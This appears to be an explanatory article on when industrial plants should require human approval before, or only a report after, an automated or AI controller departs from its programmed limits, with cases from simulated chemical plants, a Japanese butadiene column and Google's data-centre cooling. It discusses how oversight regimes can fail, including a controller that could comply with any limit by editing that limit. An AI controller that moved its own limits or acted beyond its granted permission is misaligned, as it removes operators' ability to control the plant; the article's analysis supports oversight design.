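# Human approval before versus after autonomous overrides in industrial control systems

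## How plants are controlled, and what counts as an override

An industrial control system is the equipment and software that run a physical process such as an oil refinery, a power station or a waterworks. Much of the work is done automatically, following limits, sequences and procedures that engineers set in advance. Operators in a control room watch the process and step in when something goes wrong. Some automated systems can also depart from what the engineers set, which is called an override. For example, a system might take a process outside its usual limits to prevent a shutdown. Plant owners must decide whether a person has to approve an override beforehand, or whether the system may act first and report later. The choice depends largely on which part of the control system acts, and on what backup equipment is in place if the action turns out badly.

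### From the valve up to the safety system

The smallest unit is the control loop. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards institute, describes its three parts. A sensor measures something, say a pressure. A controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the value it is supposed to hold. An actuator, usually a valve or a motor, carries out the correction. The arithmetic is modest. A common type, the proportional–integral controller, computes

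output = b + K·e + I

where e is the setpoint minus the measurement, K is a fixed gain, b is the normal output, and I is a running total that keeps growing while the error lasts. A basic controller of this sort may move its own valve or heater and nothing else. It also runs out of room: once the valve is fully open, the loop has nothing more to give, however large the error becomes. Flow loops are the fastest, pressure and temperature loops are slower, and loops that control the composition of a product are the slowest.

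The supervisory system sits above the basic control loops. It changes their setpoints and leaves the valves to them. It may be an optimiser, a table of rules or an AI model. Two simulation studies show what engineers let an AI model change at this level. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) puts a large language model above eight basic loops in a simulated acetone plant. The loops update once a minute. The model can move a setpoint within a fixed range, change the production rate, start a standby pump or request auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling. It cannot retune a controller or set a valve position directly. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) gives an AI model similar powers over the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have used as a test case since the 1990s.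 In that study, the basic loops act every 36 seconds, while the supervisor makes decisions at least 15 minutes apart.

Both designs go beyond ordinary practice. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber-security agencies, write in joint guidance with partner agencies that plants typically use predictive models at the operating levels and keep language models for business systems. Many plants are much less automated than that. *Supervisory control*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, lists manual control as still common.

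Operators monitor and control the process through screens. They can change setpoints, switch a control loop to manual, start and stop equipment, or order a shutdown, usually over minutes. Alarms warn operators of problems but do not act on the process themselves. Engineers set the alarm limits inside the trip limits so that the warning comes while operators can still respond.

The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and means of acting on the plant. Its only job is to force the equipment to a safe state when a measurement crosses a hard limit. This automatic protective shutdown is called a trip. NIST notes that the safety system is often independent of the basic control system, so that a controller failure does not disable it, though some modern products let the two exchange data.

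When the layers disagree, the higher-ranked one prevails. Vyas and Mercangöz show this order as four successive values for every valve and heater in their plant: the basic controller's setting, the value after the supervisory request, the value after any protective command, and the value the equipment actually delivers. The protective command overrides the values before it, but a stuck valve can still prevent it from taking effect.

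### The definition, and a column that is losing its cooling

A programmed rule is a limit, sequence, recipe step or procedure that engineers have set for the control system to follow. An override is any action by an automated system that departs from a programmed rule, regardless of the plant's condition.

An invented example makes this concrete. A distillation column separates liquids by boiling them. Vapour rises to the top, a water-cooled condenser turns it back into liquid, and the liquid collects in a vessel called the reflux drum. Some of it flows back into the column and the rest leaves as product. In the model that Vyas and Mercangöz use, two balances govern the top of the column:

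rate of pressure change = (V − F) / C

rate of change of liquid in the drum = F − (R + D)

V is the vapour arriving at the top, F is the vapour that condenses, C is the column's capacity to hold vapour, R is the liquid returned to the column, and D is the product drawn off. If the condenser loses cooling, F falls, so the pressure rises and the drum starts to empty.

Suppose the column normally runs at 1.00 bar, and its engineers have set two programmed rules. The feed must never drop below 60% of its normal rate, because with too little vapour passing upwards, liquid leaks down through the trays and the product goes off specification. The pressure must not exceed 1.12 bar; at that value the control software shuts off the feed and puts the column on standby. The separate safety instrumented system trips the column at 1.35 bar. (The three pressures come from the simulated plant of Vyas and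 Mercangöz, where 1.12 bar is the highest setpoint a supervisor may request. The rest is made up.)

Now a cooling-water pump begins to fail. The cooling valve is already fully open, and the pressure is 1.04 bar and rising by 0.02 bar a minute. If nothing changes, the column will reach its programmed limit in four minutes and the trip point in fifteen and a half. The supervisory system has two ways to keep the column off standby.

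It could cut the feed to 40% of normal, and the steam that boils the column would decrease with it. Less vapour would then reach the top, and the pressure would level off. The plant would lose output and probably some product quality, but the column would move away from danger.

It could instead raise the pressure limit from 1.12 to 1.25 bar, still below the trip point, and keep producing. This could work because vapour condenses at a higher temperature when the pressure is higher, so the same cooling water removes more heat. The pressure may then settle by itself, but it may not. Raising the limit also shrinks the gap between the limit and the trip point from 0.23 to 0.10 bar. At the present rate of climb, the pressure would cross that gap in five minutes instead of eleven and a half.

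Both actions are overrides, and they carry opposite risks. The definition therefore identifies only which actions need someone's permission, either case by case or in advance, not which overrides are acceptable.

A real column would be harder to read than this one. When Vyas and Mercangöz cut the simulated condenser to a fifth of its effectiveness at minute 10 and let nobody intervene, the plant tripped at 23.2 minutes because liquid in the reflux drum ran low, before the pressure reached its trip point. A supervisor watching only pressure would have been watching the wrong variable. In all four of their scenarios with lost condenser cooling, they found no single permitted action, such as a change in throughput or a call for emergency cooling, that would hold the plant inside its safety limits over a 30-minute projection. They did not test combinations of actions, which might have worked.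 The occasion for an override arises when no permitted action will keep the plant safe and the supervisor can only hand over to a person, shut down or break a rule.

### Neighbouring things that are not overrides

Ordinary control stays within the rules even when it makes substantial adjustments. When the cooling water in the simulated plant warmed by 3 °C, the pressure loop moved its valve from about 60% open to 69% without needing anyone's approval, and the column pressure deviated by no more than 0.011 bar.

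Control engineers already use "override" for something else. A constraint-override loop is a controller installed in advance to take over when the process nears a limit. *When are selector control strategies optimal for constrained monotone systems?* (2023) describes the general pattern, in which several controllers each enforce one constraint, a selector passes on the smallest of their signals, and only one loop is connected at a time. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) gives the example of a gas well. The operator sets the feed valve by hand, but opening it too far could pull the well below 170 bar and damage the reservoir. A pressure controller therefore calculates its own valve position, and the selector uses the smaller of the two. The operator can always close the valve further but can never open it past the safe point.

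The takeover is itself a programmed rule, so nothing here departs from one. Skogestad writes of a similar loop in the same scheme that "override" is "a bit misleading because this is the optimal thing to do". In Alhazmi's plant, loops of this kind cut production as the reactor pressure approaches its trip limit. N. L. Ricker designed them in 1996 and, Alhazmi reports, described them as automated operator interventions for extreme conditions. That description is fair, but because engineers wrote down every step beforehand, these interventions no longer count as overrides. The invented column could have had such a loop, reducing the feed to 60% as the pressure neared 1.12 bar, but going to 40% would still have been an override.

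Skogestad's other case is a cow barn where a fan keeps carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million. If the barn cools to 0 °C, the control scheme drops that limit and slows the fan to save heat. If carbon dioxide then reaches 3,000 parts per million, the scheme drops the temperature limit and speeds the fan up again. Neither step is an override, because the engineers ranked the limits in advance and wrote these exceptions into the programmed rule.

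A bypass is a human act that disables a protection. InstrumentationTools, a trade site, lists "override", "defeat", "disable", "force", "inhibit" and "muting" as other names for it. The site explains that readings and alarms continue during a bypass, but the safety logic no longer acts on them, so the trip cannot happen. Industry has long expected people to get permission first. BFPA's *Bypassing Safety Controls* (2024), a safety rule from the British fluid-power trade association, requires workers to obtain authorisation before they disable safety equipment or deviate from a procedure. Raising the column's pressure limit differs from a bypass because software does it and the trip at 1.35 bar stays active. Disabling the trip through software would also be an override, and the most serious kind. Vyas and Mercangöz give their AI model no command that could disable the trip.

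Malfunctions are the last thing to distinguish from overrides, and the plant's condition is a poor way to tell them apart. In one of the faults that Vyas and Mercangöz inject, a pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low, so the real pressure climbs above its setpoint even though the controller works exactly as programmed. In another, a vent valve can open to only 20% although the protective logic commands it fully open. In both cases the plant is in a state it should not be in, but no system has overridden a rule. Conversely, if the supervisory system in the invented column raised the pressure limit and the pressure then settled at 1.10 bar, that would be an override even though the column never left its old range.

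Overrides are harder to distinguish from malfunctions when the fault lies in the supervisory system itself. A workable test is whether the system selected the departing command through its normal operation. An AI model that misreads the alarms and needlessly lifts the pressure limit has still made an override, though a bad one, whereas a corrupted message that happens to lift the limit is a malfunction. An outside observer could not tell the two apart, so the distinction is only as reliable as the stored record.

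### Three hard cases

An optimiser sets the column pressure to 0.90 bar, a value no operator at the plant has ever used. The permitted range is 0.90 to 1.12 bar, so this is not an override unless a written procedure for the present situation requires something else. It may still be a mistake. Vyas and Mercangöz warn that a setpoint inside its range does not guarantee a safe result. In one of their runs, the reflux drum was leaking and a language model lowered the drum's level setpoint, which its interface allowed. The plant tripped at about 23 minutes; without intervention, it would have lasted until about 46. If a plant requires human approval only for overrides, that action will go ahead without approval. Widening the definition of "override" to cover unusual actions would be the wrong fix, because "unusual" has no clear boundary and operators would have to approve much of what an optimiser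 does. Narrower ranges or automatic checks on each proposed action address the problem more directly.

At 1.35 bar, the safety system in the simulated plant trips, stopping the feed and steam and fully opening the cooling water, whatever the supervisor has requested. Vyas and Mercangöz call these forced commands "overrides", but they don't meet the definition used here because the safety system is following its own programmed rule, which outranks the production rules by design. The distinction matters because a requirement for human approval of overrides must never apply to trips.

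Of the three, the learned controller is the hardest to apply this definition to. CISA and ASD's ACSC distinguish machine learning, which makes decisions from data "without being explicitly programmed", from older automation such as ladder logic, in which engineers write out each condition. A controller trained on data contains no written rules, so it can only break the rules that people have put around it, such as the range for each setpoint, the minimum feed, and the procedure for a cooling failure. Those rules have to be taken as people last set them. If the controller can edit its own limits, changing a limit counts as an override, because otherwise the controller could comply with any limit by moving it. If engineers put no rules around the controller, then by this definition it never makes an override, and no approval or report is due. That would be a gap in the engineering, which the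 engineers have to close by writing the limits before they switch the controller on.

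## Four ways to authorise an override

Once engineers have written down the limits, someone must decide who may allow the control system to operate outside them, and when. Plants can choose from four basic arrangements.

Under case-by-case approval, a person must agree to each override before it takes effect. With a veto window, the system announces an override and carries it out unless a person objects within a set time. With standing permission, people approve a range of overrides in advance, and the system may then make any of them without further approval. With a later report, the system carries out the override and then reports it to a person.

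| | Case-by-case approval | Veto window | Standing permission | Later report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The operator on shift, or a manager the operator calls | The system, unless the operator objects | Engineers and managers set the range; the system picks the occasion | The system |
| When | After the proposal and before the action | Before the action, until the window closes | Days or months before the action | At the moment of action; people review it afterwards |
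| On what information | Current readings and the proposed action | The same, if the operator sees the announcement in time | Studies, forecasts and past data, without the readings on the day | For the system, current readings; for the reviewer, the outcome as well |
| What silence means | Refusal | Consent | Nothing, because nobody is waiting for an answer | Nothing, because the action has already happened |
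| What people can still prevent | The whole override | The whole override, until the window closes | Later overrides in the range, and the rest of one under way | Only effects that have not yet occurred |

An operator may say nothing because they agree, because another alarm has their attention or because they have left the room. Software can rarely distinguish these cases, so the plant has to decide in advance how to treat silence. Treating it as refusal is not always safe, because the programmed rule then stays in force even when following it would be dangerous.

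Plants can combine these forms. For example, standing permission works well with a later report of each use. If a plant relies only on later reports, the last human decision before an override is the decision to switch the system on.

### The failing condenser under each form

In the earlier invented example, the pressure in a distillation column is 1.04 bar and rising by 0.02 bar a minute. In four minutes it will reach 1.12 bar, the limit that puts the column on standby. The supervisory system can raise that limit to 1.25 bar or cut the feed to 40% of normal, which is below the permitted minimum.

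Suppose the control system proposes the higher limit and the plant requires case-by-case approval. The operator sees the pressure, how fast it is rising and that the cooling valve is fully open. If they approve at minute three, when the pressure is 1.10 bar, the system raises the limit. If they are on the phone to the pump crew and don't answer by minute four, the column goes to standby and they can no longer approve the change. The plant loses production, but the column is in a state that its engineers chose.

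With a two-minute veto window, the same operator is still on the phone when the window closes, so the system raises the limit at 1.08 bar. The margin below the trip point has shrunk by more than half, and nobody has looked at it. A longer window would help only up to a point, because the standby would come on before a four-minute window closed. If an operator needs five minutes to notice the message, check the column and decide, this override cannot have a meaningful veto window.

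In this example of standing permission, the plant's process engineer, safety engineer and production manager signed a document six months ago. It allows the supervisory system to cut the feed to as little as 40% for up to 30 minutes when the cooling valve is fully open, the pressure is above 1.03 bar and rising, and the reflux drum is at least a third full. The system therefore cuts the feed immediately, while all four minutes remain. The operator sees the feed fall and can restore it. The document does not cover raising the pressure limit, so the system would still need approval to do that.

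If the system reports an override only after making it, how useful the report is depends on how soon it arrives. Suppose the system raises the limit when the pressure is 1.04 bar. If the operator hears a minute later, at 1.06 bar, they can restore the old limit and lose nothing. If they hear after five minutes and the pressure has kept climbing, it is at 1.14 bar, and restoring the old limit would shut off the feed at once. Timing matters less when the override is a feed cut, because the operator can reverse it at any time, although they cannot recover the production already lost.

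### Levels of automation, and Billings's terms

Researchers were grading arrangements like these long before anyone put AI models in control rooms. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed ten levels of automation. They range from level 1, where the person does all the planning and the computer only implements it, to level 10, where the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

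Case-by-case approval is level 5, where the computer selects an action and implements it if the person approves. A veto window is level 6, where the computer informs the person with ample time to stop the action. A window too short to use leaves the operator no better off than at level 7. A later report is level 7, where the computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did. At levels 8 and 9, the computer tells the person only on request, or only if it judges that they should know. Neither level is enough for a later report, because the person may never learn of an override and so could not review it.

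Standing permission has no level of its own on the scale, because the scale grades one decision at a time and a standing permission lets the system take some decisions alone but not others. Under the signed document, the column's supervisory system works at level 7 when it cuts the feed to 45% and at level 5 when it proposes a cut to 35%.

Aviation has a second set of terms for the same problem. The NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) distinguishes three ways for pilots to manage automation that flies the aircraft. In management by delegation, the pilot gives the autopilot a heading or an altitude, and the autopilot holds it unless it cannot. In management by consent, the automation pursues the goals the pilots have given it but needs their agreement before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. Billings's example is the Airbus A320, which will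 not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot takes an enabling action. In management by exception, the automation does everything the mission requires unless the pilot intervenes.

Case-by-case approval is a form of management by consent. But while the A320's pilots agree to start a descent they have already planned, an operator who approves an override agrees to depart from the plan, usually with less time to think. Management by exception is looser than a veto window, since a flight management system can fly a whole programmed route without announcing each step and waiting for objections. Standing permission is most like delegation because people set the terms beforehand, though its terms cover departures from the rules.

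Billings thought consent attractive because it keeps pilots aware of what the automation is about to do and gives them a chance to stop it. But Billings also said the consent had to be informed, and wanted more research on how to keep it from becoming perfunctory. *Management by Consent in Human-Machine Systems* showed this worry was justified. In its simulator experiment, pilots often failed to detect conflicts in the actions they had to approve.

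*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for management by consent, most often because pilots wanted control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. These preferences are weak evidence about safety, but they suggest that operators won't want the same form of authorisation for every override.

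### A butadiene column in Yokkaichi

An AI controller at ENEOS Materials' chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, began under case-by-case approval and later received standing permission. The plant purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by distillation. Conventional automation could not handle one of its columns. Operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026).

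Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, proposed a controller based on reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Yokogawa (2022) separates three jobs that AI can do in a plant: suggesting setpoints to operators, entering setpoints for existing control loops, and moving the valves itself. The Yokkaichi controller moves the valves, which is more than Vyas and Mercangöz allow the language model in their simulated plant.

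The project began in August 2020. Yokogawa trained the controller on a simulator, then checked it against past and live operating data and checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. For six months the operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. A recommendation did not move the valves unless an operator entered it. This was the most laborious form of case-by-case approval, and strictly level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, since the operators carried out the actions themselves.

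The controller then took over and ran the column from 17 January to 21 February 2022, for 35 days (840 hours), without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." The controller worked within rule-based limits, and the plant's alarms, interlocks (devices that block an action unless set conditions hold) and other safety systems stayed active. ENEOS had also planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned.

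Operators take back control by stopping the AI and returning to the ordinary control system. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether it was all right to stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, but none of them stopped it. They had the means to withdraw the permission but seem to have been unsure whether they had the authority, so it is worth settling this before the first night shift.

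After a maintenance shutdown, the test continued for almost a year while the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C. The controller maintained product quality and cut the steam used to maintain the liquid level by 40% compared with manual control. In March, Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller. The staff say the model works within ±5% of the target level, and they hope to tighten that to ±2%. According to Sakura's 2026 account, in coverage sponsored by Yokogawa, the controller had been in routine production for more than four years with no model-related problems.

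A Yokogawa executive told Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* that the column used to need manual intervention around the clock, but that with the AI running, "the operator did not need to do anything". Operators still monitor the column and can stop the AI.

Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the AI model changed after the 35-day trial. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model remained in use after the plant made modifications during the shutdown. In the staff's account, a new, more stable version started up in April 2022. If the staff are right, the trial tested a different version from the one ENEOS adopted, and the year-long test is the better evidence for the AI's current permission.

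In these accounts the controller stays within its limits, so none of its valve movements is an override. ENEOS has given the controller standing permission to make decisions that operators used to make, but humans still control the limits.

### Google's cooling, from advice to direct control

Google made the same move in its data centres, but because the operators who approved the changes wanted to stop doing so. Pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove the heat that the servers produce. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) described neural networks that recommended more efficient settings for this equipment. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommendation would keep the data centre within its operating limits. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

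Those operators learned some useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), they found that the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. The new version acted directly every five minutes, making 288 decisions a day, more than anyone would want to approve one at a time. One operator told VentureBeat that automation had allowed finer adjustments, made more often and with fewer mistakes (*Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems*, 2018).

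Google replaced the operators' vetting with limits and automatic checks. The AI system discards actions in which it has low confidence and tests the rest against safety constraints set by the operators. The local control system then checks the chosen action against its own constraints. If the AI system violates a constraint, control passes to a neutral state. Operators can leave AI mode at any time, which returns control to the older on-site rules.

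Google also confined the AI system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller energy savings for greater reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. The savings still grew from 12% to around 30% in nine months. The 40% figure from 2016 came from testing at a live data centre, while the 30% figure compares a twelve-month average with historical performance, so the difference between them does not measure the savings lost to the limits.

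In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) let a controller set the fan speeds and water valves of many dozens of cooling units on a server floor every 30 seconds, which is too often for a person to approve each change. Instead, the controller was authorised to act within a safe range for each control, based on past operation, and a maximum change per step, to protect the hardware. It spent three hours making random changes within those limits to learn how the room responds. For sites without past data, Lazic and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious range and widening it gradually.

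*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) has the fullest account of how people give and withdraw such a permission. It describes tests of a related controller, BCOOLER, at two sites outside Google: a university's chiller plant and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The researchers worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. By default, a conventional rule-based program ran each plant. BCOOLER's recommendations had no effect until an operator flipped a switch to enable AI control. The plant then followed them without further approval.

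Control went back to the old program automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce any action. People on either side could also switch it off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. After a manual stop, Trane had to switch BCOOLER back on by hand.

The clearest occasion for an override is when every option breaks a rule, as happened when BCOOLER had no action to offer. BCOOLER gave up control rather than pick the least bad option. Between runs, the engineers worked out which constraints conflicted and changed them with Trane. They also found several occasions when the old program had taken actions that the constraints denied to BCOOLER, and relaxed those constraints too.

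BCOOLER cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes this as evidence from two live experiments rather than from a broad, durable rollout. This is a fair classification because each test lasted three months.

Current practice at Google's own data centres is less clear. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes operators who review and implement the system's recommendations, with more automation planned. That conflicts with Gamble and Gao's first-hand account, eight years earlier, of direct control by the system. Unless Google has gone back to recommendations since then, the magazine is wrong.

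### Does standing permission count as prior approval?

In terms of timing, approving a class of situations in advance does count as approval before the override. The person with authority who agreed to it probably had more time and better studies than an operator has at three in the morning. Someone who approves a single case doesn't see all of it either. The column's operator agrees based on a few readings, which fit many different states of the plant. In that sense, case-by-case approval also covers a class of situations, though a very small one.

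A person who approves a class of overrides cannot notice what is unusual about a particular case. Suppose the engineers had permitted a higher pressure limit whenever the cooling valve is fully open and the pressure is rising. That class includes columns whose reflux drum is nearly empty, and in the simulated plant of Vyas and Mercangöz, the drum caused the trip. An operator who glanced at the drum level might well have refused the override, but the engineers' permission would have allowed it.

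This suggests asking whether the approvers would agree to each case in the class if they saw it. If they would agree to every one, asking again would add little, and the permission is in substance prior approval. But nobody has approved a case the approvers would have refused, even if they signed a permission that covers it.

This test is hard to pass. Luo and colleagues found that a facility manager can easily tell whether a situation breaks a constraint, but struggles to list all the constraints in advance. After long discussions they arrived at 59 constraints on BCOOLER's actions and 24 on the resulting measurements, but the list still contained mistakes. Some constraints contradicted each other, and some were so tight that the old program also broke them. These mistakes mostly made the permission too narrow, which wastes energy. The same difficulty can just as easily make a permission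 too wide, and that mistake may go unnoticed until it causes an accident.

Approvers may also not foresee what the system will do within the limits. BCOOLER used about one decision in twenty to explore, favouring promising actions with uncertain effects. It made a decision every five minutes, so it ran about 14 experiments a day on a working building. A manager who turns on such a system should know that they are authorising these experiments too.

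A class therefore has to be narrow enough that its cases all deserve the same answer. Permission to do "whatever is needed to avoid a standby" is too broad, because it amounts to reporting overrides afterwards, with only formal approval beforehand. A permission can also be too narrow. If engineers fix every condition and the exact response, they have written a new programmed rule, and a system that follows it overrides nothing, like the barn fan in Skogestad's example. Under a real standing permission, the old rule stays in force, and the system may depart from it but does not have to.

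Permissions also become outdated as the plant changes after they are signed. In the buildings that Luo and colleagues studied, chillers lost capacity as dirt and scale built up, and temperature sensor readings drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. During the experiment, engineers also made several changes to the software that passed BCOOLER's commands to the equipment. An expiry date prompts a review of the permission, and the next maintenance shutdown is a natural choice for that date.

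A failed sensor should immediately suspend any permission that depends on its readings, and so should a broken constraint. Replacing the AI model is harder to handle. Luo and colleagues retrained BCOOLER every day, so a permission tied to one version would have lapsed daily. A permission tied only to the limits would survive retraining, but then every action inside the limits has to be acceptable, and Vyas and Mercangöz showed in their leaking-drum example that a permitted setpoint can still trip the plant. Luo and colleagues' workable compromise was to test models against a few dozen known relationships, such as that two chillers use more energy than one when the building needs little cooling, and let the combined score largely decide whether to deploy a new one.

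Under standing permission, the approval comes from the engineers who defined the class of overrides, in a document the operator on shift may never have read. Billings observed something similar in aircraft, where hard limits put the designers, rather than the pilots, in ultimate command. Being able to switch the system off does not mean the operator has approved the override. Billings mentions the argument that even a yaw damper, which steadies an aircraft's nose automatically, works by consent because pilots can disable it. By that reasoning, operators consent to whatever any machine with an off switch does, and "consent" no longer distinguishes the actions they approved from the ones they didn't.

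Standing permission therefore counts as prior approval only in cases that the people who granted it would have accepted, and only while the plant and controller are still the ones they assessed. Otherwise, the plant's operators are relying on reports made after an override, and they should make sure they get them.

### What bypass permits add

Process plants already have strict rules for giving people advance permission to disable, or bypass, a protection. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, requires plants to authorise each bypass, indicate it to operators and record it in a log. A plant may keep running with a protection bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough. Engineers must also define how long a bypass may last. Many sites put all this on a permit form.

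On the invented column, a technician might need to test the pressure sensor that triggers the trip at 1.35 bar. The permit would name that sensor, give the reason and expire after, say, four hours. Meanwhile, an operator would watch a second pressure gauge, with orders to shut off the feed and steam by hand if the reading reached a stated value.

The permit is case-by-case approval of one act, disabling the trip. For the next four hours, it works more like a standing permission, because nobody approves each occasion when the trip would otherwise have acted. The permit's scope and duration are limited for this reason.

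The permissions at Yokkaichi and in the two cooled buildings are much wider. The Yokkaichi permission covers every movement of two valves, and the one for the buildings covers twelve kinds of setting, from chiller temperatures to the number of pumps running. BCOOLER handed the plant back on alternate days under the test schedule, but Yokogawa mentions no expiry date in its accounts of Yokkaichi. The extra breadth is defensible because the existing protections stay in place. If the Yokkaichi controller moves a valve badly, the alarms and interlocks can still limit the damage. A bypass removes the protection that would have caught such a mistake, so the permit has to provide a substitute.

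Raising the column's pressure limit falls between the two. The trip still works, but operators have less than half as long to act before the pressure reaches the trip point. Like the bypass permit, a standing permission for that override should therefore last for hours rather than months and assign an operator to watch the pressure and the drum while the higher limit applies.

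## When to wait for approval and when to act first

Engineers can decide how to authorise each kind of override before anything goes wrong. They need to know how long the plant can wait, whether people could undo a mistake, and whether the override moves the plant towards a safe state. They also need to consider how familiar the situation is and whether the system can hold the plant safely while someone decides.

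### Time until harm and time to answer

A request for approval is useful only if the answer can arrive before the override becomes pointless. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for AI in cyber security, divides the time available for a decision by the time a competent person needs to review it. If the result is below one, there is too little time for case-by-case approval, so people must either authorise a bounded class of actions in advance or bar the system from taking the action. The second option is easy to overlook, but a lack of time for review doesn't show that the system should act.

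Estimating the time available takes one division. In Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant, the AI supervisor receives this figure for each measurement that has a trip limit:

time to limit = margin left ÷ rate of change

The rate comes from a straight line fitted to the past hour. If the trend is no larger than its statistical error, the summary shows "stable" instead. In the invented distillation column, the pressure is 0.08 bar below its programmed limit and rising by 0.02 bar a minute, so at that rate it would reach the limit in four minutes. This estimate is too long if the rise is accelerating. Engineers also have to estimate the time for every measurement that has a limit, because the one that will reach its limit first sets the deadline.

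The time available for a decision ranges from hours to seconds. In one of Alhazmi's scenarios, a change in feed composition took about four hours to push the reactor to its pressure trip, long enough to telephone an engineer at home. Pilots whose engine fails during take-off have one or two seconds to decide whether to stop. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) analysed that decision mathematically, allowing for false alerts and for pilots who misread the alert or hesitate. Inagaki concluded that the pilot should decide while the aircraft is far below V1, the speed beyond which it must continue, and that the computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. In experiments, replacing the "Engine failure" message with a clearer "Go" or "Abort" did not by itself make decisions as accurate as handing them over in this way.

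Before copying that handover, a plant should check what happens if nobody answers. Doing nothing is dangerous on the runway, whereas an unanswered request on the column only ends in standby. The automatic ground-collision system on combat aircraft, which Inagaki also describes, resembles the runway case. It warns the pilot to pull up and takes control only if the pilot does not respond, because the aircraft would otherwise crash.

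Even where a veto window is practical, it affects operators' workload as well as speed. Inagaki reports a simulation of the emergency procedure for a burst steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant. A veto window gave the shortest expected completion time, but having the system act first and report later gave operators the least mental workload.

### Process safety time, and why trips do not wait

EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, defines process safety time as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. The definition quoted in Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* ends the period earlier, at the deadline for completing the protective action. The difference matters because a process can keep moving towards danger after a valve has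 closed.

*Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining magazine PTQ, splits process safety time into the time before the measurement reaches the trip point and the time left afterwards. Suppose the invented column could start leaking at 1.45 bar. Its cooling fails at 1.00 bar, and the pressure climbs steadily by 0.02 bar a minute. The pressure takes 17.5 minutes to reach the trip at 1.35 bar and another five to reach 1.45 bar, so the process safety time is 22.5 minutes. In those last five minutes, the safety system has to read the sensor, shut off the feed and steam, and stop the pressure rising. EEMUA adds that it should be able to do this in the worst case. If the pressure could climb by 0.05 bar a minute, the system would have only two minutes.

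An operator who needs five minutes to notice, check and decide would use up the whole margin with the feed valve still open. This is the main reason trips are designed to act without approval. Acting first also risks less harm, because a needless trip loses production and puts some strain on the equipment, while a failure to trip can kill people. The approver would also have little to add, since the engineers have already decided what should happen at 1.35 bar.

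An override has an earlier deadline than a trip. It must be approved before the pressure reaches the programmed limit, or at the latest the trip point. The five minutes after the trip point are for the safety system to respond, and nobody should count them as time to decide on approval.

### Whether people can undo it

Ghanem calls reversibility the most important criterion because it limits an error to a recoverable loss. But an "undo" command is weak evidence that people can undo an action. In *Can You Undo It?*, a study of AI agents that change files and databases, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the previous state in full, the party restoring it must be able to do so without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

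A setpoint usually meets the first two conditions, because the old value is in the log and the operator can type it back in. But restoring the setpoint may not return the plant to its earlier state. Product that has gone off specification stays that way, and if a tanker has already taken it to a customer, the third condition fails too.

Restoring the old state can also do new damage. Waghmare and Sufi found that when a second person edited another paragraph of a file after the AI agent's change, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work in every test. On the column, an operator might increase the liquid returned from the reflux drum to suit a higher pressure. If a reviewer then restores only the old pressure limit, the feed shuts off, less vapour reaches the condenser, and the increased return flow helps empty the drum.

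Several reversible steps can add up to an irreversible one. In one of Alhazmi's runs, an AI model made five changes between hours 4.0 and 9.6 in response to a disturbance that would have settled on its own. Each change passed the automatic checks. Together they set off a slow oscillation that drained a vessel and tripped the plant at hour 16.5, almost seven hours after the last change. A reviewer at hour 10 might still have prevented the trip, but a weekly review could only have explained it. Whether a change can be reversed therefore depends on when it is reviewed and on what else the system has done.

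### Towards a safe state, or away from it

The column's two possible overrides are cutting the feed, which moves it towards a safe state, and raising the pressure limit, which moves it away from one. An override towards a safe state is the better candidate for acting before approval, because a mistake mostly means lost production, provided that the engineers have identified the safe state correctly. Stopping is usually safe for a motor, as Analog Devices notes, but not if the motor is keeping an aircraft in the air.

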